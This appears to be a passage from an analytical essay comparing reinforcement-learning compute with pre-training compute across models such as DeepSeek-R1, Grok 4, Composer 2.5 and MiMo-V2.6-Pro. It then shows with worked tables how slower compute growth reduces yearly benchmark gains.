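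Epoch AI's main reference point was DeepSeek-R1. It estimated that R1's RL generated 2 trillion tokens and therefore used about 20% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply much less. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would total about 53 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each, which would take roughly 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of pre-training compute. R1 had further RL, but probably not enough to explain a nearly fortyfold gap in tokens.

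R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours for pre-training, a larger share than it had of FLOP. RL does less computation per GPU-hour because generating text uses the chips inefficiently, so its share of FLOP understates its share of cost. In a later analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training.

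Developers have disclosed more since then, though they count different things:

| Model | Date | Relative to pre-training | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours for RL |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | RL compute, read from a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost of all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Compute for all post-training |
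| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% | Compute for all of Cursor's own training |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 15% | RL cost against estimated pre-training cost |

The Grok figure comes from a chart in xAI's launch video, which Ord reproduces. The chart shows RL compute growing between Grok 3 and Grok 4 until it roughly equals pre-training compute.

The percentage for Composer 2.5 is based on Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, which reports that about 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and RL. That is about 5.7 times the remaining 15%. Some of the 85% was probably further pre-training on code, so the share for RL alone is lower. Cursor is also an unusual case because it started from an open model that another company had paid to pre-train. The comparison of post-training with pre-training for Composer 1.5 comes from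 Digital Applied.

Pre-training MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost an estimated $17 million. The model has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. The estimate assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 25% of their theoretical speed and costing $2 an hour. Xiaomi's $2.6 million for RL is 15% of the estimated pre-training cost, or between 6% and 29% across the range of speeds and prices that Epoch AI considers plausible. The same method gives about 9% for Flash.

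Microsoft AI's model seems to belong with the lower figures. By the same rule of thumb, a thousand steps of reinforcement learning on its STEM specialist would take about 1% of its pre-training compute if rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens. Several thousand steps would then take several per cent, not counting the other two specialist models or the attempts that the filter rejected.

Epoch AI's forecast has held up in part. RL reached the scale of pre-training at xAI within about two months, and at Cursor by early 2026. Elsewhere, growth may have slowed before RL reached that scale. If DeepSeek had raised its RL compute tenfold every four months from R1-Zero's level, its RL compute would have matched its pre-training compute by the summer of 2025. In December, DeepSeek said only that its total post-training compute exceeded 10% of its pre-training compute. The true figure could be much higher,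 but DeepSeek also named too little post-training compute as a weakness of open models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much compute they use for RL, so it is impossible to tell whether growth has settled at fourfold a year. In February 2026 Ord thought that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it equalled pre-training, and about tenfold again after that. Cursor's plans fit the expectation that growth must eventually come from larger budgets. It is working with SpaceXAI to train its next, much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, instead of adding more RL to the same base.

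It may not be best to spend as much compute on RL as on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used its fitted law for chess models to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between the two. RL's best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. This trend suggests that RL should get a larger share as budgets grow, but the models were tiny, and coding could need a different split.

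### What slower growth does to progress

Slower growth in compute would slow progress even if the return on each tenfold increase stayed the same. Take a coding model that gains 10 points every time its RL compute grows tenfold:

| Years from now | RL compute, growing 10-fold a year | Points gained | RL compute, growing 4-fold a year | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 | 4 times | 6 |
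| 2 | 100 times | 20 | 16 times | 12 |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 30 | 64 times | 18 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, the model gains about 6 points annually, or 10 × log₁₀(4), and takes 20 months to gain 10 points, compared with 12 months if compute grows tenfold a year. At the pace of o1 and o3, a tenfold increase every four months, it would gain 30 points a year, so slowing to fourfold annual growth would cut annual progress by four-fifths.

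All of these cases lie on the same straight line when score is plotted against the logarithm of compute, but when score is plotted against release date, the line bends as compute growth slows. Shrinking yearly gains across a series of model releases are therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns unless the developer also says how much compute each model used. Yearly gains can also rise while compute growth slows. If a better recipe doubled the gain to 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, fourfold annual growth would add 12 points a year, compared with 10 points from tenfold growth under the old recipe.
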